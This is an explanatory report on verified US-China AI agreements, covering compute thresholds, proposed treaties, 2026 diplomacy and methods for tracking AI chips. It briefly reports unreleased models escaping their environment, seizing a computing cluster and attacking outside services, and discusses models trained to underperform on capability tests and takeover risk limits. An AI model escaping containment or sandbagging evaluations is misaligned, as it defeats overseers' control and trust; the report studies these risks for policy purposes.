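# Verified International AI Agreements and Their Effect on Domestic Innovation

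## What is a verified AI agreement, and how could it affect a country's own developers?

A verified AI agreement is a commitment between states to limit or disclose some of their advanced AI work, with a way for each state to check whether the others are complying. The idea comes from arms control, where inspectors have visited missile bases, reactors and chemical plants for decades. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would count specialised computer chips or check how those chips are being used. As of December 2026, no such agreement exists. There are detailed proposals and a growing body of engineering research, and a series of meetings between the US and Chinese leaders has produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

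Whether a verified AI agreement would hold back a country's own AI companies or protect them depends largely on its terms. At the demanding end, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. It would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous kinds of research, but leave today's safe applications available. Developers would have to make major changes to their business plans. At the mild end, two governments might only promise to tell each other about very large projects, which would mean some extra paperwork for developers.

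### What such an agreement consists of

AI systems need compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply, usually tens of thousands of them together in a data centre. Developers use compute for training, which creates or improves a model, and for inference, which is running a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The total is a multiplication:

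total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running

A run of 10^27 FLOP would keep 100,000 chips busy for about 116 days if each chip sustained 10^15 useful operations a second. With 200 of these chips, the same run would take about 158 years. So many proposals attach their rules to compute mainly because 100,000 chips, which need a building and a large supply of electricity, are harder to hide than a research idea.

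An agreement starts with a rule. For example, two states might each promise to give the other 60 days' notice before beginning a training run above 10^27 FLOP. That figure is a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which some duty applies. Such a rule can at least be checked, while many attractive promises, such as "AI will remain safe", give an inspector nothing to look for. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of twelve that includes Chinese and Western scholars, treats turning goals into concrete, checkable claims as a separate step and cautions that the available ways of checking differ considerably in maturity.

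Each state next declares its relevant data centres, its chips and perhaps its planned training runs. A declaration is useful even if the state lies in it, because inspectors can compare it with what they find. If they find a large data centre that is missing from the list, the omission is itself a violation, and they don't need to prove what the chips inside were for.

Monitoring means gathering evidence. A state can do some of it from outside without permission, using satellites, signals interception and other methods that arms controllers call national technical means. The rest, such as site visits, record checks and devices inside the data centre, requires the host's cooperation. Hosts usually want managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

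Verification in the full sense includes judging the evidence as well as gathering it. The evidence will often be ambiguous. The same chips can do training or inference, so a surge in a data centre's power use might come from a secret training run or from heavy customer use. Stricter judging will catch more violations but also lead to more accusations against innocent companies. The parties also have to decide whether each government judges the evidence for itself or a joint body does.

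The last part is a response to violations, which can range from a private question to ending the agreement. Timing matters more than severity. A breakout is a secret or sudden departure from the agreement to gain a lead, and the response window is the time a state has to respond before the breakout becomes decisive. Suppose inspectors need five months to notice a breakout and governments need another month to agree on what happened. If the violator needs a year to gain a decisive lead, the other side still has six months to act. If the violator needs only four months, verification has failed, because inspectors notice the breakout a month after it becomes decisive.

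### How developers could lose, and how they could gain

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have the most at stake. They would pay directly for staff, lawyers, monitoring equipment, secure rooms for visitors, and chips that stand idle or run slower during a check. They could also lose time if they had to give notice or wait for permission before starting work. A 60-day wait would be serious in a field where the leading model changes every few months.

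Companies and security officials worry that inspections could expose confidential business information, from customers' data to training methods. The worst loss would be a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most leading companies in the United States and China probably already know industry-level technical metrics, so sharing them would hardly shift the balance. That seems plausible for aggregate figures that companies choose to publish, but much less so for what an inspector could see inside a data centre.

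An agreement could also prevent some research, either because a rule forbids an experiment or because a company drops it when approval is too much trouble. This is the hardest loss to estimate. Nobody sees the results of work that never happened, so both high and low estimates deserve suspicion.

The largest possible gain for a country's developers is that the agreement would also bind their rivals. A company may want to test a model for another three months but release it now because it fears that a competitor will not wait. If the competitor is under the same rule, and everyone can see that it is, the company can keep testing with less fear of falling behind. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification could let both countries pace automated AI development, meaning deliberately limit its speed, without trusting each other naively. In July 2026, leading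 figures from the major developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing, which suggests that at least some people in the industry see a benefit in it.

An agreement might also give developers a common set of rules, so that a single set of tests satisfies several governments. It might win them customers, since a hospital or ministry in a third country cannot examine a foreign model itself and may prefer a supplier whose claims an outsider has checked. It might also make sweeping bans less likely. After a grave accident, legislators in a hurry could ban whole classes of AI work, but if an inspection system already existed, they could tighten its rules instead. This last benefit is the most speculative, because it depends on an accident that would otherwise provoke a hasty ban and on legislators choosing stricter inspections instead.

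These gains and losses would fall on different companies. A developer at the frontier would benefit most from the agreement's limits on its rivals. A start-up that builds products on other companies' finished models would not be inspected, but it might wait longer for a better model.

### The cost of the rule and the cost of the check

A developer that obeyed the 60-day notice rule without being inspected would still have to wait 60 days, so the wait is a cost of the rule. The hours its staff spend preparing records, the equipment in the data centre and the risk that an inspector learns something valuable are costs of the check. In general, the cost of the rule is what a developer loses in going from no rule to obeying one without inspection, and the cost of the check is whatever more it loses once inspection begins.

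Direct costs and exposed secrets come mostly from checking compliance with an agreement, while delay and forgone research come mostly from the rule itself, although slow inspectors can also cause delay. These sources are easily confused. A company may blame inspectors for a delay caused by the rule they enforce, and a supporter may cite cheap, discreet inspection technology as proof that an agreement's burden is small, even when the rule forbids the company's most promising research. Where domestic law already requires the same tests or reports, an international rule adds little, and most of the new burden comes from checking compliance.

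A country can rely on its rival being bound only if the agreement includes both a rule and a way to check compliance. Without the check, each side has to guess whether the other is complying, and a government that is guessing will hesitate to restrain its own companies. The check may therefore make the rule worth accepting for the country, even if it looks like pure overhead to the company being inspected.

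How much an agreement restricts developers depends partly on how well inspectors can check compliance. Suppose governments want to forbid one dangerous kind of training, but inspectors cannot tell it apart from harmless kinds. The governments can accept the uncertainty, or they can forbid all training above a certain size, which would also block harmless projects. Better inspection would cost more, but it could leave developers freer by letting governments forbid only the dangerous kind.

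### Innovation and leadership

People in this debate often conflate innovation, the rate at which a country's developers produce new and better things, with leadership, their position relative to foreign rivals. A rule can slow innovation without affecting leadership.

The form of an agreement's limit on AI development matters as much as its strictness. Suppose one country's best models are eight months ahead of another's, and both countries are advancing at the same speed. If an agreement halves both speeds, every advance arrives later, which harms innovation, but the follower now needs sixteen months to reach the leader's present level, so the lead measured in time doubles. If the agreement instead sets a fixed ceiling at the leader's present level, the leader stops and the follower matches its capability after eight months. The leader then keeps only the advantages that the ceiling doesn't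 affect, such as lower costs or a larger customer base. Real competitors copy, hire and occasionally steal from each other, so neither case would play out so neatly.

Public objections from Washington mostly concern US leadership in AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump agreed in September to an AI alert system with China but expressed reluctance to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This objection is strong against restraint by one country alone, but its strength against mutual restraint depends on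 the rule and on whether verification works.

### US-China diplomacy in 2026

The United States and China set a narrow precedent in November 2024, when they reached an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper published by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, suggested building on that agreement with an official dialogue about military AI.

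The May 2026 summit in Beijing between Trump and President Xi Jinping led to broader talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement. Former US officials defended the talks as serving US interests, telling Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could presumably support the talks for the same reason, to gain insight into American companies.

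China and the United States held a first exchange on AI in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry described it as part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations and gave no details of its content. Days later Xi came to Washington for a three-day summit. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) judged that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to continue the dialogue. Their texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and called the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version said "in November 2026" and "AI". It is also not settled whether two-party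 talks are the right place for rules. 吴 and 冯 (2026) reported in *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said on September 28 that the United Nations should remain the main channel for AI governance, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

On November 10 Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later the public statements still did not specify who would staff that line or what would follow an alert.

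Trump and Xi met for the third time in 2026 on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described warm gestures despite friction over AI chips. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to the official Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which mentions no inspections or other checks. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump also opposed global rules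 that could constrain AI at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

There is no clear public sign that the November dialogue took place. It may have been part of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Yet on November 24, five days after that meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, still carried a caption describing the next round as due in November. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session or any result from one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

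None of this amounts to verification. The incident channel lets one government tell the other that something has gone wrong, if it chooses to. The published terms do not limit AI work, require a list of data centres or chips, allow anyone to inspect a data centre, or set any consequence for failing to report an incident. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions contains something like a rule, but neither side has published a way to check it. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the US think tank IAPS, proposes a fuller design with technical subgroups and a joint review after each incident, modelled on the talks in which the two countries' armed forces discuss encounters at sea. This would still fall short of verification, because a review could better explain incidents that both sides already know about but would not find those that a government wanted to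 hide.

The 2026 arrangements therefore impose almost no burden on developers, and they do not bind a rival either. In Caixin, Abiri suggests that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. If the two governments agreed on these requirements, companies would for the first time have a shared rule, and each government would have a reason to ask whether the other's companies were obeying it.

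## What would an agreement forbid, and what could developers still do?

The lightest proposals for an AI agreement would require developers to report incidents, give notice of large training runs or test models before release. Heavier ones would limit the automation of AI research, cap training compute or restrict research itself, and the heaviest would halt frontier development. All these rules would apply to building and running models in data centres, not to AI inside drones or missiles. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, warns that detailed regulation of such devices faces severe political obstacles.

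### Reporting incidents and large training runs

Under an incident rule, a developer must tell its government when something goes badly wrong, and the government passes the report to the other parties. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recounts how unreleased OpenAI models escaped their closed environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. An incident rule would make it illegal to keep such an event quiet. Reporting would take some staff time and cause some embarrassment, but the developer could still train and sell whatever it liked. The channel that the United States and China agreed to in September is a voluntary version of this rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested common incident-reporting standards among democracies. These would be easier to negotiate, but American officials would not receive reports of accidents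 in Chinese laboratories.

Requiring advance notice restricts developers a little more, because they can no longer begin a large training run in secret. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) outlines a US-China agreement of this kind. Any training run above a computation threshold, which Daley doesn't specify, would be illegal unless the developer had declared it beforehand and accepted monitoring. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that would reveal any tampering. A joint technical secretariat would compare extracts from those records with chip inventories and could request managed access if they didn't match. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and on the consequences, such as closer inspection or a suspension of market access.

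Daley's agreement does not limit capability. A developer that files its declaration can train as large a model as it can afford, and the rival government gets only a warning. Even this mild rule could be intrusive to check. To judge whether a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what the training program does. The monitor would also have to discover a secret run before the developer had finished and copied the model. Daley concedes that a country expecting a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would have no reason to sign.

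### Tests before release

If an agreement required models to pass a test before release, launches would take longer and developers would occasionally have to drop a product. They could still train any model they liked and use it internally. This would leave a large gap in the agreement, because a company's best model may have its greatest effect inside the company, by helping to build the next one.

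AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, proposes a way to close the gap. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from everything a company was doing, including its unreleased models, and the company would have to keep the risk below a limit. The example limit is about a 1% chance per month of an irreversible AI takeover. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the combined chance would be

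1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%

The group calls this enormously high by the standards of aviation, but its example assumes a 75% risk if companies go at full speed. Such a rule would reward safety work directly, since a company with strong evidence of safety could move faster than its rivals. It would also depend on the assessors' judgment, and a hostile government could use it against one company more easily than it could use a rule about compute.

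### Limits on automated AI research

Frontier developers increasingly use AI systems to write the code and run the experiments that lead to the next models. If AI did all of this work, progress might speed up sharply. This was the concern behind the July 2026 letter on pacing, which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed. The letter did not specify what pacing would involve.

In August the Institute for Progress proposed an if-then approach. Analysts would identify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move chips and staff into other work. They could serve more customers, build new applications, or try to make further automation safer by improving the models or strengthening society's defences. The institute wants early measures to be worthwhile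 even if the danger proves small, and to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

Nothing would change for developers below the thresholds, and those above them would keep their chips, staff and customers. The institute argues that AI could still improve much faster than it does today and that innovation as a whole need not slow. This is plausible for compute, since a chip that trains models can usually run them too. It is less convincing for people, because someone who designs training methods may not be good at building software for hospitals, or may not want to. The proposal gives no figures for its thresholds, so nobody can yet say when, or whether, they would affect companies.

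The AI Futures Project suggests figures for American rules that could later become international. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. If it had 100,000 chips, only 5,000 would remain for making better models in private. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, but the duty to publish would weaken the incentive to cheat. A company that misused its 25,000 safety chips would pay for all the work, and its competitors would get the results. To close other loopholes, companies would agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside.

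The group also describes an alternative that would not restrict compute. Developers could use AI in their research, but only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. In November the AI Futures Project (2026) called verified disclosure of how companies divide their compute "a promising first step toward pacing the frontier". Governments could start with disclosure and decide on quotas later.

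### Plan A: a moving ceiling and public methods

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, goes much further. It describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, from 2030 to 2040. It presents this policy, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries first declare their compute and pause all new training. Companies can keep serving customers with their existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency", with every frontier company publishing its algorithms and giving outsiders access to its models. The companies keep the weights secret, because a covert project could use them and anyone who had them could remove a model's safeguards.

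Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, says companies such as Anthropic in the US and DeepSeek in China would still train and sell models, but in data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect. Models would have a capability ceiling, which the two governments would raise together at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on safety. The number of chips could keep growing in the meantime. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, quotes a cap that lets production of compute and robots grow fourfold each year. In 2032 the American limit would be 5 billion H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

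Leading developers could no longer keep their methods secret. Plan A treats this secrecy as their main advantage over competitors, and would remove it so that companies have less reason to race. That would also remove much of the private reward for inventing a better method, though a start-up could use the best methods in the world for free. Companies that publish their models' weights, as many Chinese developers do, could no longer do so for advanced models. One of Plan A's authors has said that the plan would still work acceptably without the ban on publishing weights.

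Some bans would be hard to foresee. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, quotes an episode in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators object because safety checks happen before release and would miss anything a model learned later. The American president and Xi bargain and threaten until both countries ban the technique. The critique objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disputes, which leaves them to the relative power of the two sides. An author replied that even this loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the present. That may be true for safety, but a company deciding whether to spend two years on a new technique would have little idea whether it could use the result.

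### A fixed cap on training compute

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty of November 2025 would set a much lower, fixed limit, banning any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Anyone could train a model below 10^22 FLOP without approval.

A run of 10^27 FLOP, the size in the earlier example of a notice rule, would be a thousand times over the limit. Even DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24, would have broken it. People could go on using existing models. What developers could still build follows from a common rule of thumb, in which a token is a fragment of a word in the training text:

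training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 1 billion weights on 1.6 trillion tokens of text takes just under 10^22 FLOP, and training one with 10 billion weights on 16 trillion tokens takes just under 10^24. Companies could therefore train small specialised models freely and medium-sized ones with permission, but not a new general model on the scale of the leading 2025 models.

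The treaty would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect university departments and small companies as well as large ones. If each chip sustained 10^15 useful operations a second, an unmonitored cluster of 16 could reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for requiring approval, in about a week. It would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in larger sites, but they would have to find all the chips first, which is a separate problem.

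Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean forgoing beneficial AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks through verification, and hurting industry and financial markets. They accept this because they think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe and consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. A government that thought the danger was far smaller would have little reason to agree to these terms, however well the inspections worked.

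### Why a compute threshold ages

A limit in FLOP restricts how much computation goes into a model, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. Suppose that better algorithms and data halve the compute that a given capability requires every year. Then a run's value, in terms of what the same compute could do when the treaty began, is

equivalent compute = actual compute × 2^(years since the start)

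After two years, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to one of 4 × 10^24, about what DeepSeek-R1 used, and after ten years to one of about 10^27. Scher and colleagues expect models at their threshold to become more capable, potentially much more. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that a compute cap alone would not pause AI development, even one below what developers commonly use.

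Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by using more compute for inference. A reasoning model may solve a problem in an hour that it failed to solve in a minute, and the developer has no new training run to declare. Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because large runs are fairly visible, but not as a permanent substitute for measuring capability.

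A fixed cap allows better models over time. To hold capability steady, governments would have to keep lowering it, which would bring in smaller companies and universities. A notice rule becomes too broad over time, because more companies cross the threshold as chips get cheaper. Hundreds of ordinary companies then have to file paperwork meant for a handful of frontier developers, much as old export limits on computers came to cover everyday machines. Governments could test capability directly, but a developer might train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this, for example by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appeared.

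### Restrictions on research

Better algorithms make a compute cap less effective, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. They would add restrictions on work that makes the treaty harder to verify, which might include methods for training one model across many scattered sites.

Counting chips does little to help enforce such a rule. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers made about half of the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. The draft treaty would let anyone keep twice that many chips unmonitored and use ten times that much compute without approval. This problem is partly offset because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the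 frontier usually have to test their ideas at a scale that is easier to notice.

Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance. Eight are for finding secret projects, and they include paying whistleblowers, interviewing researchers, issuing international search warrants and running sting operations. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's leading developers. AI systems could scan their code for forbidden work, outside auditors could work full time in their offices, and inspectors could oversee monitoring software on employees' computers. Reviewers could examine research plans before work starts and papers before publication. Another five check what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher acknowledges that some of the measures are not ready and that others might prove undesirable. Five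 of the 28, such as public warnings from national leaders, are not verification in the usual sense.

These rules affect ordinary science the most because they apply to what people study and write, as well as what they do with large machines. Scher cites estimates of the number of relevant researchers that range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable figure. A doctoral student with an idea for more efficient training might have to register the project, submit the paper for review and answer an inspector's questions, which would lead some students to choose another subject.

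Scher guesses informally that criminal penalties would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. This guess doesn't cover related research that people might drop to be safe. How much they would drop depends on where governments set the boundary between banned and permitted research, which Scher deliberately leaves open.

Plan A would deal with dangerous algorithms in the opposite way, by making research public so that governments can see what to ban. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued for restricting the spread of new ideas instead. An author replied that limits on speech would probably damage public debate about AI's risks, but was open to them if there were enough political support and some way to reduce the harm.

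### A halt

The simplest kind of halt, which the AI Futures Project suggests for a temporary pause, would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. They could not train new models, but they could still sell existing ones, make them cheaper to run and build products around them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have a similar effect on frontier developers, potentially for decades. A halt would suit companies with popular products much better than a start-up still raising money to train its first model.

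The *AI 2040* scenario also describes a stricter option, Plan S, in which all major countries ban AI research, the research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that quotes this description, argues that a ban and a taboo probably wouldn't be enough, and that slowing progress so much would likely take massive and intrusive surveillance. *AI 2040* expresses sympathy for a halt, but says that even a well-run one could plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

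### Time limits and exits

A company might keep a research team together through a two-year pause, but probably not through one with no end date. Finke looked at how earlier arms control and environmental treaties end, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None of them sets conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their terms for ending mostly cover how a dissatisfied state can leave.

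For AI, Finke recommends a fixed initial period. A new international organisation, founded at the start, would then specify when development could safely continue. Governments would probably raise the compute cap in steps. An agreement that expired on a set date would be easier to verify, because the date would be beyond dispute, but developers who were confident of it would spend the last months preparing to race. Keeping the agreement in force until experts agreed that AI was safe would tie its end more closely to the danger. However, companies would have a strong financial interest in influencing the experts, and governments might not share the experts' priorities.

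Finke would also let a state leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. A country outside the agreement that acquired enough chips to match the leaders would still have to build a data centre, so members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The notice period is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements that earlier researchers compared, but developers would remain under the cap until it ended.

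This calculation assumes that a country trying to catch up still has something to build. Under Plan A, the data centres would already exist and the banned techniques would be widely known. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a country breaking the deal could gain a big advantage almost instantly by using all those techniques at once.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* proposes to deter countries from breaking the deal by having them build new data centres where they could lose them. China would build in Canada, and the United States would build in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese machines, and China would destroy them to prevent their capture. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. Developers would therefore depend on computers that their own government might destroy, and lenders would presumably charge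 much more to finance such data centres.

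## How would inspectors find undeclared chips?

A notice rule, a compute cap and a halt all depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. If inspectors visit only the data centres a state declares, the state can break the agreement somewhere else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites the precedent of Iraq, where international nuclear inspectors failed to detect a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because they relied heavily on visits to known facilities.

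*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides inspectors' work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. The eight proposals it reviews focus mostly on monitored chips, where inspectors check what the chips compute and can cut the power as a last resort. The other two tasks are linked, because if every new chip goes straight into a monitored data centre, a hidden stock cannot grow, and inspectors only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began.

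### Counting new chips

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips and the parts and machines they require. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make almost all advanced processors, and it also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need. Inspectors could count chips at a handful of factories and follow each chip through testing and packaging to a data centre. They could also compare records. If a packaging plant received enough memory for a million chips but reported making 900,000, it would have to explain the difference.

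Koopmanschap and Barten would also block transfers to unmonitored buyers by default and stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track. They think this would be technically sufficient today, because a secret factory could not make frontier chips. They do not cover legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's tracking.

The weak point in this plan is chips made in China. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, from the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Counting chips in Taiwan would miss much of that supply, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough memory. But Chinese memory production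 is growing, so a ten-year treaty could not rely on the shortage.

### Following chips after they are sold

Chips become harder to track once they leave the factory. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through distributors, who supply many small, scattered resellers. Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that the US export control agency could introduce within about a year. Many of these checks would also suit an international agreement.

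They suggest starting with a registry that lists each chip's serial number and owner. The agency could then pick chips at random and ask their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had sold the chips abroad would struggle to produce them in time. If a share *d* of an owner's chips is missing and the agency asks for *n* of them, then

chance of requesting at least one missing chip ≈ 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

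Twenty requests would include at least one missing chip 88% of the time if 10% of the chips were missing, but only 18% of the time if 1% were. The method is therefore much better at detecting wholesale smuggling than small losses. Honest owners would lose the use of a few chips for some days, although the agency could lend them replacements. Under a US-China agreement, a joint body would presumably have to receive the chips, since neither country would want to send them to the other's embassy.

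Location checks could run much more often. A trusted server at a known place sends a chip a message, the chip replies with a code that only it can produce, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time sets a limit:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Nvidia is developing such a system, and a bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The method works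 only once a chip is installed and connected, so it would not detect a theft from a warehouse. A sophisticated owner might also distort the timings.

A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, because many developers rent their compute. Auditors could use a cloud provider's billing records and usage logs to add up how much computation each customer bought. Providers would have to share some of this information, since a customer can rent from several of them at once. Avellar and Grunewald would apply such audits only to large customers in high-risk countries, because the records are commercially sensitive.

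Physical visits still help when the records look wrong, but they can fail too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The indictment alleges that they deceived inspectors after the real machines had gone. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should confirm that the equipment works and that the people showing them around are who they claim to be.

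Smuggling under export controls gives some idea of how many chips could escape detection. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Mismatched customs records are another possible sign of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large.

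These figures probably overstate how many chips would be smuggled under an agreement that both governments wanted to keep. Reselling banned American chips is legal within China, so the trade is currently illegal only at the exporting end. But if the Chinese government decided to cheat, it could do much more than private smugglers to hide chips.

### Finding chips that already exist

Tracking new chips does nothing about the millions already in use. Most would enter the system through declarations, which inspectors could compare with production:

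missing chips = chips made − chips declared − chips scrapped

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's public data to show how much outsiders can learn about where chips are and who owns them. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but had placed only about 15% in identified facilities. These figures appear to count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a correction of about a million H100-equivalents as around 5% of the total.

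The remaining 4.5 million are not necessarily hidden. About 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers that the data doesn't separate by company. The other 3.4 million belong to known smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists small cloud providers, research laboratories, government-backed projects, and businesses that run their own models among the owners in this group. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

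A million H100-equivalents in one place would still nearly match Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre by compute, which has about 1.1 million according to Epoch AI. Public accounts are also too rough to establish how many chips are missing. The correction in the changelog, which removed chips that Epoch AI had counted twice, was about as large as the whole missing stock. Inspectors with access to factory and sales records should be able to count more accurately.

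Outsiders have become much better at finding data centres. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database of located data centres covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, according to its *Methodology*. A small research group did this mostly with public information, so intelligence agencies can presumably do more. But the remaining sites will be harder to find, because Epoch AI generally looks for the largest sites first, and most of those it has found are in the United States, where local governments publish building and pollution permits.

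### What satellites and power records show

Epoch AI's search for data centres often begins with a news report. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through satellite images of the county and found freshly cleared land and buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A large AI data centre usually has cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, while a warehouse of the same size rarely has all three.

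Researchers can also estimate a site's size by counting its cooling units, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

power for computing ≈ number of cooling units × capacity of each ÷ overhead

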